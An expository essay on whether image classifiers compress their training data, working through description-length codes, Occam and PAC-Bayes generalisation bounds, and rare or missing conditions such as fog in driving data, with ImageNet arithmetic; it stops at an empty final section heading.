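# Image classifiers as compressors of their training data, and what finite training sets leave out

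## What an image classifier learns, and the argument that it compresses its training images

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of what is in it, usually from a predefined list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers. To make one, people collect photographs, label each one correctly, and have a computer adjust the numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels. After that, the numbers stay fixed, and people use the network to classify new photographs.

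Training turns a large set of pictures into a fixed list of numbers, which looks a lot like compression, and engineers often describe it that way. People draw two opposite conclusions from this description. The hopeful one is that a network can fit so much data into its numbers only by learning regularities, which carry over to new pictures. The pessimistic one is that no finite set of pictures contains every car in every kind of weather, so the network is bound to miss some, which matters a good deal if it is steering a vehicle.

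### Training, loss and the held-out test

The photographs with their names are the *training set*, each photograph's name is its *label*, and the adjustable numbers are the *weights*. The review article *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) explains the procedure with a system that has to tell houses, cars, people and pets apart. The network takes in an image and produces one score per category. Before training, these scores are useless. A formula called the *loss* turns the mismatch between the scores and the correct label into a single number. The training software then adjusts the weights, which the review compares to knobs. It works out which direction to turn each knob to lower the loss, turns them all slightly, and repeats.

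The usual public example is ImageNet, whose most popular subset has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. GluonCV's *Prepare the ImageNet dataset*, a tutorial for a computer-vision software library, loads them 128 at a time. At that batch size, one pass through the set takes about 10,000 updates to the classifier's parameters, and training normally takes many passes.

A network with enough weights can classify its training images correctly and still be useless on others. Researchers therefore score it on a *held-out test set* of images kept out of training. ImageNet has 50,000 images for checking a network during development and 100,000 more for testing. The *generalisation gap* is the error on new images minus the error on the training images. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation lists two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, an older network still commonly used as a reference point.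 The network's top-scoring class is correct for 76.1% of ImageNet images with one set and 80.9% with the other, which comes from a newer training recipe.

Such a score is informative about later use only under the *i.i.d. assumption* that the training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of contents. This assumption easily fails for a car's camera. If the training images come mostly from dry days and the car then drives in snow for the first time, there is a *distribution shift*, and the snowy images are *out-of-distribution*. Yuille and Liu (2018) point out in their opinion paper *Deep Nets* that the sample must also be large enough to represent the distribution.

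The list of classes can also be incomplete. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet divides its probability among 1,000 classes, and the probabilities always add up to one, so even a photograph of something outside the list gets a name from it. This is called *closed-set* recognition. Driving requires *open-world* perception, in which new kinds of object and new conditions can appear after training. It also requires *detection*, which means finding one or more objects in a scene that is mostly background. Besides giving a car the wrong name, as a classifier can, a detector can miss it entirely.

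### Bits and the length of a description

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and eight bits make a byte. The *description length* of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a code that sender and receiver have agreed on. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of the string 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which has 10,000 digits but can be printed by a one-line program. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it contains the whole sequence.

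The one-line program can also extend the sequence, which bears on both conclusions about classifiers. If we replace the 2,500 in it with a larger number, it prints digits beyond the last one recorded. Those digits are correct only if the source of the sequence continues as before, and the program's brevity alone cannot guarantee that.

In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) turned the idea into a method for choosing models. The number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed to have produced them, and the method picks the model that gives the shortest description. The same criterion determines the model's structure and its parameter values. In the later *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling*, Rissanen added that the resulting model may be taken to contain all the statistical information that the chosen class of models can extract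 from the data.

The 1978 paper dealt with time series. The step to neural networks came with Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagine a sender who has the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits a correction for every case where the network's output differs from the correct one. The total cost is therefore

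bits for the weights + bits for the corrections.

A more elaborate network reduces the corrections but takes more bits to transmit. The network and the corrections together form a *two-part code*, and the best network is the one that makes their total length shortest. Hinton and van Camp claim that a network generalises well when its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training cases. Later work turned this claim into theorems.

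### The argument in numbered premises

The gloomy conclusion can be laid out as a chain:

1. Training keeps regularities of finitely many images in a fixed number of bits.
2. What the weights keep covers only what those images show or imply.
3. Cars, and the conditions in which cameras meet them, vary more than any set of images records.
4. So a trained classifier will miss some cars under some conditions.

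The chain as a whole is a reconstruction. Its parts have authors, though none of them argues from 1 to 4 in this form.

The theory behind premise 1 comes from Rissanen and from Hinton and van Camp, but they describe what a good learning procedure should aim at, not whether ordinary training achieves it. Writers more often state the premise without this qualification in informal work. Karpathy, who led the computer vision team of Tesla's Autopilot, wrote in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that a network is "effectively a compressed/compiled version of your dataset". He was advising readers to look through their data by hand before training anything, because the data helps explain the network's mistakes later. The idea is a good working assumption, but Karpathy offered no measurement to support it.

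Premise 2 is closest to Yuille and Liu's picture of a network's weights as a "dictionary of templates". Such a network can represent an enormous variety of image patterns and interpolate between them, but it cannot go far beyond the patterns in its training set. They call this a rough conceptual picture, and it doesn't explain what "imply" means in the premise. Suppose a training set has red cars by day and blue cars both by day and by night. The set implies quite a lot about red cars at night if the network has separated colour from lighting, but much less if the network has only stored templates. Yuille and Liu treat it as an open question whether networks can learn features that separate visual properties in this way, and a good part of the dispute depends on the answer.

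Premise 2 also omits the knowledge that designers build into a classifier. Hinton and van Camp mention forcing groups of weights to be identical, based on the natural symmetries of a task. The GluonCV tutorial resizes and crops each training image at random, which trains the network to treat a car slightly to the left, or slightly larger, as still a car. Neither piece of knowledge comes from the photographs. So the premise needs the qualification "or what the designers built in", and it then no longer follows solely from the fact that the training set is finite.

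Yuille and Liu are the direct source for premise 3. They write that the set of real-world images is infinitely large, so any dataset, however big, will struggle to represent it. For example, datasets for autonomous vehicles almost never contain babies sitting in the road. They support the premise by calculating how fast combinations of viewpoint, lighting and surroundings multiply. They make an exception for medical scans, which vary little in context (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum), and expect networks to do extremely well on them.

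Yuille and Liu also don't draw the conclusion. They say that none of the failures they list is necessarily fatal, and that the failures can be overcome in particular tasks and domains. They expect that a different kind of model, which builds scenes from reusable parts according to rules, could learn from finite data and still handle a practically unlimited range of images. So they attribute the trouble to the combination of a finite dataset and a particular kind of learner. Getting from premise 3 to the conclusion requires evidence that present networks are still that kind of learner, which a 2018 paper can't provide.

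The conclusion is trivially true if it means only that every real classifier makes mistakes. Even without conditions such as snow or babies, ResNet-50 with the better of its two sets of weights still puts the wrong class first for about 19% of ImageNet images. The claim worth testing is that errors concentrate in conditions missing from the training set, and persist there even when the held-out score is excellent.

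The "fixed number of bits" also matters oddly little to this chain of reasoning, because a machine that stored every training photograph in full would have exactly the same gaps in its collection. But the hopeful conclusion depends entirely on compression.

### Compressing the images, or compressing the labels

"The network compresses its training data" can mean two things, and people who use the phrase often slide from one to the other.

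The claim that a classifier compresses its training images can mean that its weights are a compressed version of the *images*, as a JPEG file is a compressed version of a photograph. Some networks are built to compress their inputs. *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network* (Hinton and Zemel, 1996) describes an autoencoder, which has one set of weights to turn an input into a shorter representation and another to turn that representation back into an approximate copy of the input. Even in an autoencoder, the compressed version of a picture is its representation, and the weights are used to encode and decode it. An ordinary classifier has no decoder. It is trained to give the same answer to very different pictures of a car, and the loss doesn't require it to keep enough detail to redraw any of them.

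It can also mean that the network compresses the *labels*, for someone who already has the images. Hinton and van Camp meant it this way, since their receiver has all the inputs. Blier and Ollivier (2018) set up the problem the same way in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Alice has images and their labels, Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Blier and Ollivier explicitly distinguish this problem from using networks for lossy compression of data and from shrinking a network to fit on a phone.

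The label version has exact arithmetic behind it. If Alice and Bob share a model that gives probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ of image xᵢ, she can send all n labels in

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits,

give or take one bit for the whole message. A label to which the model gives probability 1/2 costs one bit. One with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 1/1000, which is blind guessing on ImageNet, costs almost 10. Blier and Ollivier point out that this sum is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers. So ordinary training does shorten a description of the labels, quite literally.

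But it shortens only half of the two-part code. Bob also needs the model, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't count the bits needed to send it. Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, and Hinton and van Camp show that in their setting this penalty is a crude measure of those bits. It is crude because it assumes that Bob needs every weight to the same fine precision, when a network may work just as well with many of its weights only roughly specified.

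### What the sizes settle

Each ImageNet label picks one of 1,000 classes, which takes log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so the 1,281,167 training labels take about 12.8 million bits. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights according to PyTorch's documentation, or about 818 million bits at 32 bits each. (The documentation lists the file at 97.8 MB, apparently counting 1 MB as 1,048,576 bytes.) GluonCV lists the archive of training images at 138 GB, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue gives 155.84 GiB for the training, validation and test images together.

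| | Total | Per training image |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels, listed plainly | 1.6 MB | 10 bits |
| ResNet-50 weights, 32 bits each | 102 MB | about 640 bits |
| Training image files | 138 GB | about 860,000 bits |

The weights take about 64 times the space of the labels, and the image files take roughly 1,350 times the space of the weights.

The weights come to 80 bytes per training picture, while the average picture file is about 108,000 bytes, even though ImageNet's JPEGs are already compressed. The weight file could hold about 950 such files out of 1.28 million, which for all practical purposes rules out a faithful copy of the whole set. The weights may still contain recognisable traces of some pictures, but these figures don't support the idea that they hold a blurred version of all of them. If one doesn't ask what survives, any procedure that turns 138 GB into 102 MB is "lossy compression",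 including one that keeps the first 950 pictures and deletes the rest.

The weights are much larger than the labels, however, so taken at face value, these networks expand the labels. Alice would have to send Bob 102 MB of weights to avoid sending a 1.6 MB list. Blier and Ollivier find the same imbalance at a smaller scale. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times the uncompressed size of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

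However, file size is a poor guide to description length, which is the length of the shortest code that still produces a working network. ResNet-50's 102 MB is only an upper limit on that length. An untrained ResNet-50 also fills 102 MB, yet Alice could describe its random weights in a few bytes by sending the random number generator's starting number. PyTorch's two sets of trained weights are the same size but differ by almost five percentage points in accuracy. To meet Hinton and van Camp's condition, ResNet-50's weights would have to contain well under 12.8 million bits of information, or half a bit per weight. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained networks get that low.

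Even a very short code for the labels would not refute the gloomy argument. Yuille and Liu recall that fish were easy to detect in Caltech101, an early image dataset, because they were the only objects with water behind them. The rule "water means fish" is very short and labels all those fish correctly, but it fails on a fish at a market stall.

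## What a short description proves about new images

A theorem supports the hopeful conclusion. If a classifier has a short description, its error on new images is very unlikely to be much higher than its error on the training images. Results of this kind are called *Occam bounds*, after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. The proof has two steps and shows how short the description must be.

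### From one classifier to all of them

Take a classifier that somebody chose without looking at the training images. Its *true error* R is the fraction of all images from the source that it gets wrong, and R̂ is the fraction it gets wrong among n images drawn independently from that source. R̂ works like an opinion poll and usually comes out close to R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the poll is too flattering by ε or more:

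P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

With 50,000 images, the right-hand side falls to 5% at ε ≈ 0.0055. So ImageNet's development images are enough to estimate a finished network's error to within about half a percentage point, as long as nobody used them to choose the network. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, admit that the theory "may appear a bit academic" because held-out images already show whether a network generalises. They hope that it will identify which measurable properties of a network are responsible for generalisation.

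The training images can't serve as a poll in this way, because training chose the weights for doing well on them. Suppose 1,024 people toss coins to guess ten yes-or-no labels. On average, one of them gets all ten right, but that person still has only a 50% chance of guessing the next label. Training a ResNet-50 with 32-bit weights likewise selects from 2 to the power of 818 million possible settings of the weights.

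The remedy is to make the inequality hold for every candidate at once. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several bad things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the textbook version, which gives each of the N candidates an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. This adds a term ln N, which loosens the inequality.

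Equal shares are wasteful if some candidates are much more plausible than others. Suppose instead that every classifier h has a codeword of |h| bits, and that no codeword is the beginning of another. Someone who writes down bits by tossing a coin starts with the codeword of h with probability 2^(−|h|). Since no sequence can start with two different codewords, these probabilities add up to at most 1 (this is *Kraft's inequality*). So each classifier can have a failure probability of δ·2^(−|h|), and the total stays below δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the code satisfies

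true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

"Every" includes whichever one training picks. The square root is therefore an upper limit on the generalisation gap.

An ordinary computer file doesn't meet the requirement on codewords, because one file can be the beginning of another. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) solve this by also counting the bits needed to state the file's length. Their simplest method adds 72 bits, which hardly matters for a neural network.

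### What the bound requires on ImageNet

For ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following limits.

| Length of the description | Bits per training image | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 102 MB (raw ResNet-50 weights) | 638 | 14.9 |
| 1.6 MB (as long as the list of labels) | 10 | 1.9 |
| 462 KB | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 115 KB | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 4.6 KB | 0.03 | 0.1 |

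An error rate can't exceed 1, so a limit of about 15 on the gap is *vacuous*, meaning it excludes nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.5, someone would have to describe the trained network in about 115 KB, almost 900 times less than the raw file. A gap of 0.1 needs about 4.6 KB, roughly 750 words of English. The limit grows with the square root of the number of bits, so a gap five times smaller needs a description 25 times shorter.

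Hinton and van Camp's condition was that the weights should contain much less information than the labels. The second row shows how much less, since the guarantee rules out nothing unless the network's description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per image. Even a description a third as long as the list of labels is too long.

A network with a vacuous limit may still generalise well. ResNet-50 is wrong on about 19% of held-out images, and the raw-file calculation would be the same if it were wrong on all of them. The calculation shows only that a 102 MB description is too long to prove anything, and the same network may have a much shorter one. Zhou and colleagues got a barely non-vacuous limit for ImageNet by compressing a trained network before applying their theorem.

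A short description also doesn't make a classifier accurate. A classifier that gives every photograph the same name needs about ten bits to specify that name. The Occam bound guarantees that its gap is at most 0.2 percentage points, but its error is 99.9%. A short description helps when the training error is also low, much as in the two-part code, although the Occam bound weighs the two differently.

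### Charging only for the precision that matters

The raw file specifies every weight to 32 bits, although small changes to the weights often don't change the network's answers. *PAC-Bayes* bounds take advantage of this by replacing the single trained network with a distribution over networks that work about equally well. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and allows some error.

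The method needs two probability distributions over weights. The *prior* P is a distribution that somebody fixes before seeing the training data. It amounts to a code, since a network with prior probability P(h) can have a codeword of log₂(1/P(h)) bits. The *posterior* Q describes the cloud of good networks that came out of training. The price is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q,

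KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

which is small if the prior already put a good deal of probability where the good networks turned out to be.

The *bits-back* argument, which goes back to Hinton and van Camp's sender and receiver, explains why this is the right length to count. Imagine a network with one weight, which can take 2³² values that are all equally likely under the prior. After training, Alice finds that 2²⁴ of those values work equally well. Sending any one of them to Bob takes 32 bits, but since any of them will do, she can use 24 bits of some other message to choose which one to send. Once Bob has the weight, he can decode the labels. He then has all of Alice's data and can rerun her training to find the same 2²⁴ good values. From the value she picked, he recovers the 24 bits of the other message. Of the 32 bits Alice sent, only the remaining 8 count toward describing the network,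 which is also the KL divergence in bits.

Lotfi and colleagues present the resulting theorem, due to McAllester, as a small change to the finite-set bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error over Q ≤ average training error over Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

If Q consists of a single network, the divergence is |h| ln 2, and the result is the Occam bound with a few negligible extra terms. For ImageNet, these terms add up to about 19, while a gap of 0.5 allows about 640,000 under the square root.

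Even a large saving may not be enough. If each of ResNet-50's weights took a net 8 bits instead of 32, the limit on the gap would fall from about 15 to 7.4. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine the idea with ordinary compression. They set many weights to exactly zero and restrict the rest to a short list of shared values, so the description consists of the positions of the non-zero weights, the list, and a pointer into the list for each of those weights. They then add random noise to the non-zero weights and subtract the bits saved by the network's tolerance to noise. They summarize complexity as "compressed size − remaining structure".

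The guarantee is also now about the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, not the error of the particular network that someone would install in a car.

### Two ways to send the labels

The Alice and Bob setup also provides a way to measure how much a network has compressed its labels. Bob gets the images in advance because a classifier doesn't need a model that could generate them. If Alice had to send the images too, their 138 GB would make any saving on the 1.6 MB of labels negligible. Since Bob already has the images, Alice can save bits only by using what the images reveal about their labels. Blier and Ollivier state as a theorem that no code can save more, on average, than the *mutual information* between images and labels, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the labels are random, the mutual information is zero, so no code can save anything on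 average.

In the two-part code, where Alice sends the weights before the labels, the weights are the hard part to encode. The code's designer has to decide how finely to round millions of weights and which values get short codewords, and a poor choice makes the network look far more complicated than it is.

The *prequential code* (from "predictive" and "sequential") avoids the decision by never sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the architecture, the starting weights and every detail of the training procedure. Alice sends the labels of a small first block of images using a code that treats all classes as equally likely. Both then train the network on that block, and because they follow the same procedure on the same data, they end up with identical weights. Alice uses the partly trained network's predictions to send the next block's labels in fewer bits. They both train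 again on everything sent so far, and repeat the process until all the labels have been sent.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, run this procedure on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. They send the labels in up to 40 blocks, with the total number sent growing geometrically from 250 to 50,000. The first 250 labels take log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits each, about 1,660 bits in total. Every later label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current network assigns to that label. The whole message will be short if the network learns the regularities early. Memorizing labels doesn't shorten the next block, because the network hasn't seen that block's labels yet.

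After the last block, Bob has all the labels. He can train on the full set and obtain the same final network as Alice. If he had owned that network from the start, the labels would have cost only L̂ = −log₂ Q_θ*(labels | images) bits, where θ* are the final weights and Q_θ* is the probability that the final network gives to the labels. The difference,

regret = L(prequential) − L̂,

is the *prequential regret*, the price of having had to learn along the way. A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly has an L̂ close to zero, so nearly the whole message is regret.

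### Does the regret measure the weights?

The message encodes only the labels, not the network's weights. But Bob ends up with the trained network as well as the labels, and Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the message therefore contained a description of the network. Yang and colleagues work out what this claim can mean.

Their answer depends on an unusual code for the weights. If we relabelled the same training images many times, with the labels varying as much as they really do for such images, and trained a network each time, some final weights would come up more often than others. The code gives more common weights shorter codewords, using −log₂ T bits for weights θ that come up with probability T. For deterministic training, where the same data always produce the same weights, the theorem is that the expected regret is at least the expected length of the weights in this code.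 If training involves fresh randomness, Alice gets those random bits back, and the same inequality holds once they are subtracted from the code length.

The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as would someone who knew only the images and the final weights and had to infer which labels were used in training. This assumption fails if the network fits its training labels badly. It can also fail under strong memorisation, when the weights almost reveal the labels. Yang and colleagues expect it to hold in typical training, where many different labellings lead to the same weights, but they have no direct way to check. The assumption is substantial because a 32-bit ResNet-50 has vastly more possible settings than ImageNet has possible labellings, so different labellings need not lead to the same weights.

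In deterministic training, the images and labels together fix the weights. Once the images are known, describing the weights therefore takes no more bits, on average, than describing the labels with the best possible code. For photographs with unambiguous labels, this description length could be close to zero, however many weights the network has. Nobody could produce a file that small, because writing down the code would require knowing in advance how labels depend on images, which is what training is supposed to find out.

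Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on test error for deterministic training with finite-precision weights. They consider a finite pool of m + n labelled images, split at random into m for training and n for testing. The limit applies only to those n test images, and extending it to all future images from the same source remains an open problem. Two things increase the description length used in the limit. The first theorem limits only the average length, and a particular training run may have an unusually long one, so the proof multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, or 40 at δ = 0.05. The code for the weights also depends on which images were used for training, so the description must also specify the split. For CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, this takes about 39,000 bits.

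With this last charge, the theorem guarantees nothing about the test error. Consider a network that gets every training image right and every test image wrong. A random split puts exactly the n images the network gets wrong on the test side with probability 1/C, where C is the number of ways to split the pool. But the theorem can exclude only outcomes with a probability below δ/(2C), and the regret lowers that threshold further. It therefore can't exclude this worst case, so its limit on the test error is 100% whatever the regret is. A little algebra gives the same result for networks that make training errors.

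The link between regret and description length doesn't depend on this step, so it still holds. Whether the regret also tracks the generalisation gap has to be tested by experiment, which Yang and colleagues do on several hundred trained networks.

### From a compressed copy to the network itself

Even a good Occam bound may not apply to the network that was originally trained. People usually get the short description by compressing the trained network f into a smaller network g that behaves almost the same. The guarantee then applies to g rather than f, because g has the short description.

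Arora and colleagues are explicit about this. Suppose that g has q adjustable numbers with r possible values each, and that its scores stay within γ of those of f on every training image. Their theorem states that, with high probability over m training images,

error of g on new images ≤ margin error of f on the training images + O(√(q log r / m)).

The *margin error* counts an answer as wrong unless the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than γ. Writing down g takes q log₂ r bits, so this is the Occam bound with the constants left out. The description may also refer to a *helper string*, such as a list of random numbers, if somebody fixed it before looking at the training data. The helper string can contain the network's random starting weights, so the description only has to record how training changed them.

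Arora and colleagues find a small g by relying on the network's robustness to noise. They trained VGG-19, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 and injected random noise at one layer, with 10% of the magnitude of that layer's input. The noise faded quickly through the later layers. A rough description of a layer is therefore good enough if its errors look like random noise. The compression procedure compares the layer's table of weights with random tables of +1s and −1s, records one number per comparison, and rebuilds an approximate layer from those numbers. More stable networks need fewer comparisons.

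They estimate that one late layer with 2.36 million weights needs only about 23,000 numbers, or 1%. An earlier layer with 590,000 weights would need almost six times as many numbers as it has weights, so the method doesn't compress that layer. They leave out constants and the effects of depth, so the figures are useful for comparing layers but not for computing a guarantee. They also trained AlexNet, another older network, on CIFAR-10 and found it less stable when trained on shuffled labels than on the real ones, as the theory would suggest.

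The theorem's result for g doesn't automatically hold for f, because the two networks need to agree only on the training images. On a new image, f could behave entirely differently. Arora and colleagues suggested extending the result to f by showing that a network that is stable on its training data is stable everywhere, but they left this to future work.

*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) gets around this with a weaker requirement. For any image, new or old, on which the network is sufficiently stable, a randomly chosen compression must nearly preserve the scores with probability at least 1 − 1/m. The paper then bounds the errors of f on new images in terms of its margin error on the training images, using g only as an intermediate step. Few training images exceed the chosen limits on instability, so few new images do either. On the remaining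 new images, g nearly copies f, so wherever f is wrong, g is either wrong or right only by a small margin. Because g comes from a small set of networks, this happens about as often on new images as on training images. On the training images g again nearly copies f, so where g is wrong or right only by a small margin, f is too.

Nobody knows the right limits on instability before seeing the data, so in their proof Grønlund and colleagues round them to whole numbers and count the bits needed to specify them. This adds roughly 830 bits for a network with 20 layers and as many training images as ImageNet has. Their limit on the gap is also smaller than Arora and colleagues'. If Δ is the description length divided by the number of images, with the other terms included, Arora and colleagues' limit grows like √Δ, while the new one grows like Δ when every training image is classified correctly by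 a comfortable margin. At Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the limits are 0.1 and 0.01.

So the objection that compression arguments apply only to the compressed copy no longer holds in general. However, Grønlund and colleagues prove the theorem for networks in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next, and only mention that the convolutional networks used for images can be handled similarly. They also leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a percentage for ResNet-50.

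### What the proofs take for granted

The union bound works because the code was fixed before anyone saw the data. Suppose someone trains a network and then announces a new code in which that network has the one-bit name "0". The formula would then bound the gap at about a tenth of a percentage point for any network, even one that had memorised random labels. The arithmetic would look correct, but the bound would be invalid because the shares of δ were assigned after the result was known.

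In practice the violations are milder. People settled on architectures such as ResNet-50 partly because they did well on ImageNet, so an architecture isn't quite independent of the ImageNet training set. The remedy is to include its description in the bit count. Starting from weights trained on a different set of images is fine, since those weights were fixed beforehand. It's also valid to fit the prior to one part of the training set, provided that n counts only the images in the other part. But Lotfi and colleagues found that using such a prior as the classifier, and checking it on the remaining images with Hoeffding's inequality, gives guarantees about as good as those from the full method. A bound of that kind is therefore mostly equivalent to a held-out test, and explains little about why the network generalises.

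The i.i.d. assumption enters earlier, inside Hoeffding's inequality. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets training image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For any positive number s,

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) × average of [e^(s(R−Z₁)) · e^(s(R−Z₂)) · … · e^(s(R−Zₙ))].

If the images are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the n separate averages. If each image also comes from the distribution that defines R, then each Zᵢ has average R, so each factor is at most e^(s²/8). Choosing s = 4ε gives the bound e^(−2nε²).

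Driving data fit both assumptions poorly. At 30 frames a second, 1.28 million frames amount to less than 12 hours of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Putting n = 1,281,167 into the formula would then greatly overstate the evidence.

The common distribution matters even more for the argument about missed cars. R is the error on images from the same source as the training set, with the same mix of contents. If that source is a fleet of cameras on dry roads, the guarantee applies only to dry roads, and errors in snow would not contradict it. The formula contains the length of the description, the number of images and δ. Collecting four times as many dry-road images would halve the limit on the gap for a network with the same description length, even though none of them would show a car in snow.

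## What theory says about rare, combined and shifted conditions

Suppose the fleet's cameras do record some bad weather, and a classifier trained on their pictures gets 2% of the clear images wrong and 60% of the images taken in fog. If fog makes up 0.1% of all images, the average error is

0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 60% ≈ 2.06%.

If fog makes up 30% of the images, the same classifier has an average error of 19.4%. Testers in a dry region would therefore think it excellent, while those on a foggy coast would refuse to install it.

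At 0.1%, even a classifier that failed on every fog image would have an average error of only 2.10%. The Occam bound limits the average, so it controls the error in fog only through

error in fog ≤ average error / share of fog.

Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% in fog this way would require an average error below 0.01%. A held-out test gives a better estimate, but only if someone sorts the images by weather. About 50 of 50,000 test images would show fog. By Hoeffding's inequality, that is enough to estimate the error in fog to within about 17 percentage points, so a 60% error would be easy to notice.

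### When a rule for fog is worth its length

The hopeful conclusion depends on compression, but compression can also be a reason to leave out a rule for foggy images. Suppose a million images are each labelled "car" or "no car", and 1,000 of them show fog. Alice can send Bob the labels for the foggy images as a plain list at one bit each, so a rule that gets all of them right saves her at most 1,000 bits. That is 125 bytes, or about 20 words of English.

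If the shortest rule for recognising cars in fog takes 10,000 bits, including it makes the message at least 9,000 bits longer. An ideal compressor would leave the rule out and treat the fog labels as noise. The rule can't save as many bits as it adds until there are 10,000 fog images, which means ten million images in total if the share of fog stays the same.

The general form of this trade-off appears in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of something is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For n images X with labels Y, and a classifier p with cross-entropy CE (measured in natural logarithms),

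K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n,

where c is a small constant. The classifier's length is divided by n, but its effect on the average cross-entropy isn't. So any rule that improves the average at all is worth including once the dataset is large enough. The fog rule improves it by at most a thousandth of a bit per image, so it needs a very large dataset.

When a classifier is confidently wrong, encoding a label takes more than one bit. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1%, for example, that label takes 6.6 bits. But Alice can avoid most of these extra bits with a short rule such as "be unsure when the contrast is low", so the ideal compressor would have a classifier that makes less confident predictions in fog.

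More importantly, only the part of the fog rule that isn't already in the rest of the classifier adds to the length. If fog just washes out the picture, the rule might be "raise the contrast, then proceed as usual", which could easily fit into 1,000 bits. So an ideal compressor drops rare conditions that need their own rule and keeps those that need only a short addition to a common one.

Gradient training only approximates such a compressor. The cross-entropy loss doesn't penalise the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and a ResNet-50 has more than enough capacity to store 1,000 extra labels. It may memorise them, as theories of long-tail memorisation would predict, in which case its error on the fog images in the training set would be zero but it would classify new fog images no better than before. The bit count gives a reason to expect what Yuille and Liu call a bias against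 rare events, but we can't use it to work out how large the bias is in any particular network.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

A rule for fog saves nothing if the training set contains no fog, and the people who collected the images may not know which conditions they missed. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next image is of a kind that appears nowhere in the sample. It seems impossible to estimate this from the sample itself, but the *Good–Turing estimate*, which bears the names of the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does so with one division:

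missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / sample size.

For example, a camera at the entrance to a car park photographs 20 vehicles: nine hatchbacks, five saloons, three vans, a tractor, a hearse and an ice-cream van. Three kinds appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/20, or 15%. The reasoning is that each photograph can be treated as a new one added to the other 19, and only the tractor, the hearse and the ice-cream van would then be new kinds. Averaged over many samples, this fraction exactly equals the average missing mass of a sample of 19, and one more photograph changes the missing mass little.

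A single condition as common as the fog in the example is hard to miss. If it makes up 0.1% of images, the chance that 10,000 independent images contain none of it is about 1 in 22,000. Many conditions that are each very rare are easier to miss. Suppose there are 10,000 unusual situations, such as a car on its roof or a car under a tarpaulin, and each occurs in one image out of ten million. Together they also make up 0.1% of images, but a collection of a million images will miss about 9,000 of them, for a missing mass of about 0.09%. Doubling the collection only reduces that to about 0.08%.

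Yuille and Liu complain that, as far as they know, learning theorists have never directly asked how large a dataset must be to represent its source. The missing mass is at least a partial answer, but it has serious limits. Like the Occam bound, it relies on the i.i.d. assumption, so photographs from a dry region can't be used to estimate the missing mass for a snowy one. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every distinct photograph is its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%, and if the only kinds are "car" and "no car", it is zero.

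The missing mass also differs from the error rate, because a classifier can be right about situations it has never seen. One that has never seen an ice-cream van may still recognise it as a vehicle, because it has seen other vans. Even if the classifier were wrong about all 9,000 missing situations, its average error would rise by only 0.09 percentage points. An increase that small can still be unacceptable in a car, and it is one reason why proving a car safe just by driving it would take so many miles.

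### Thirty-five billion kinds of car picture

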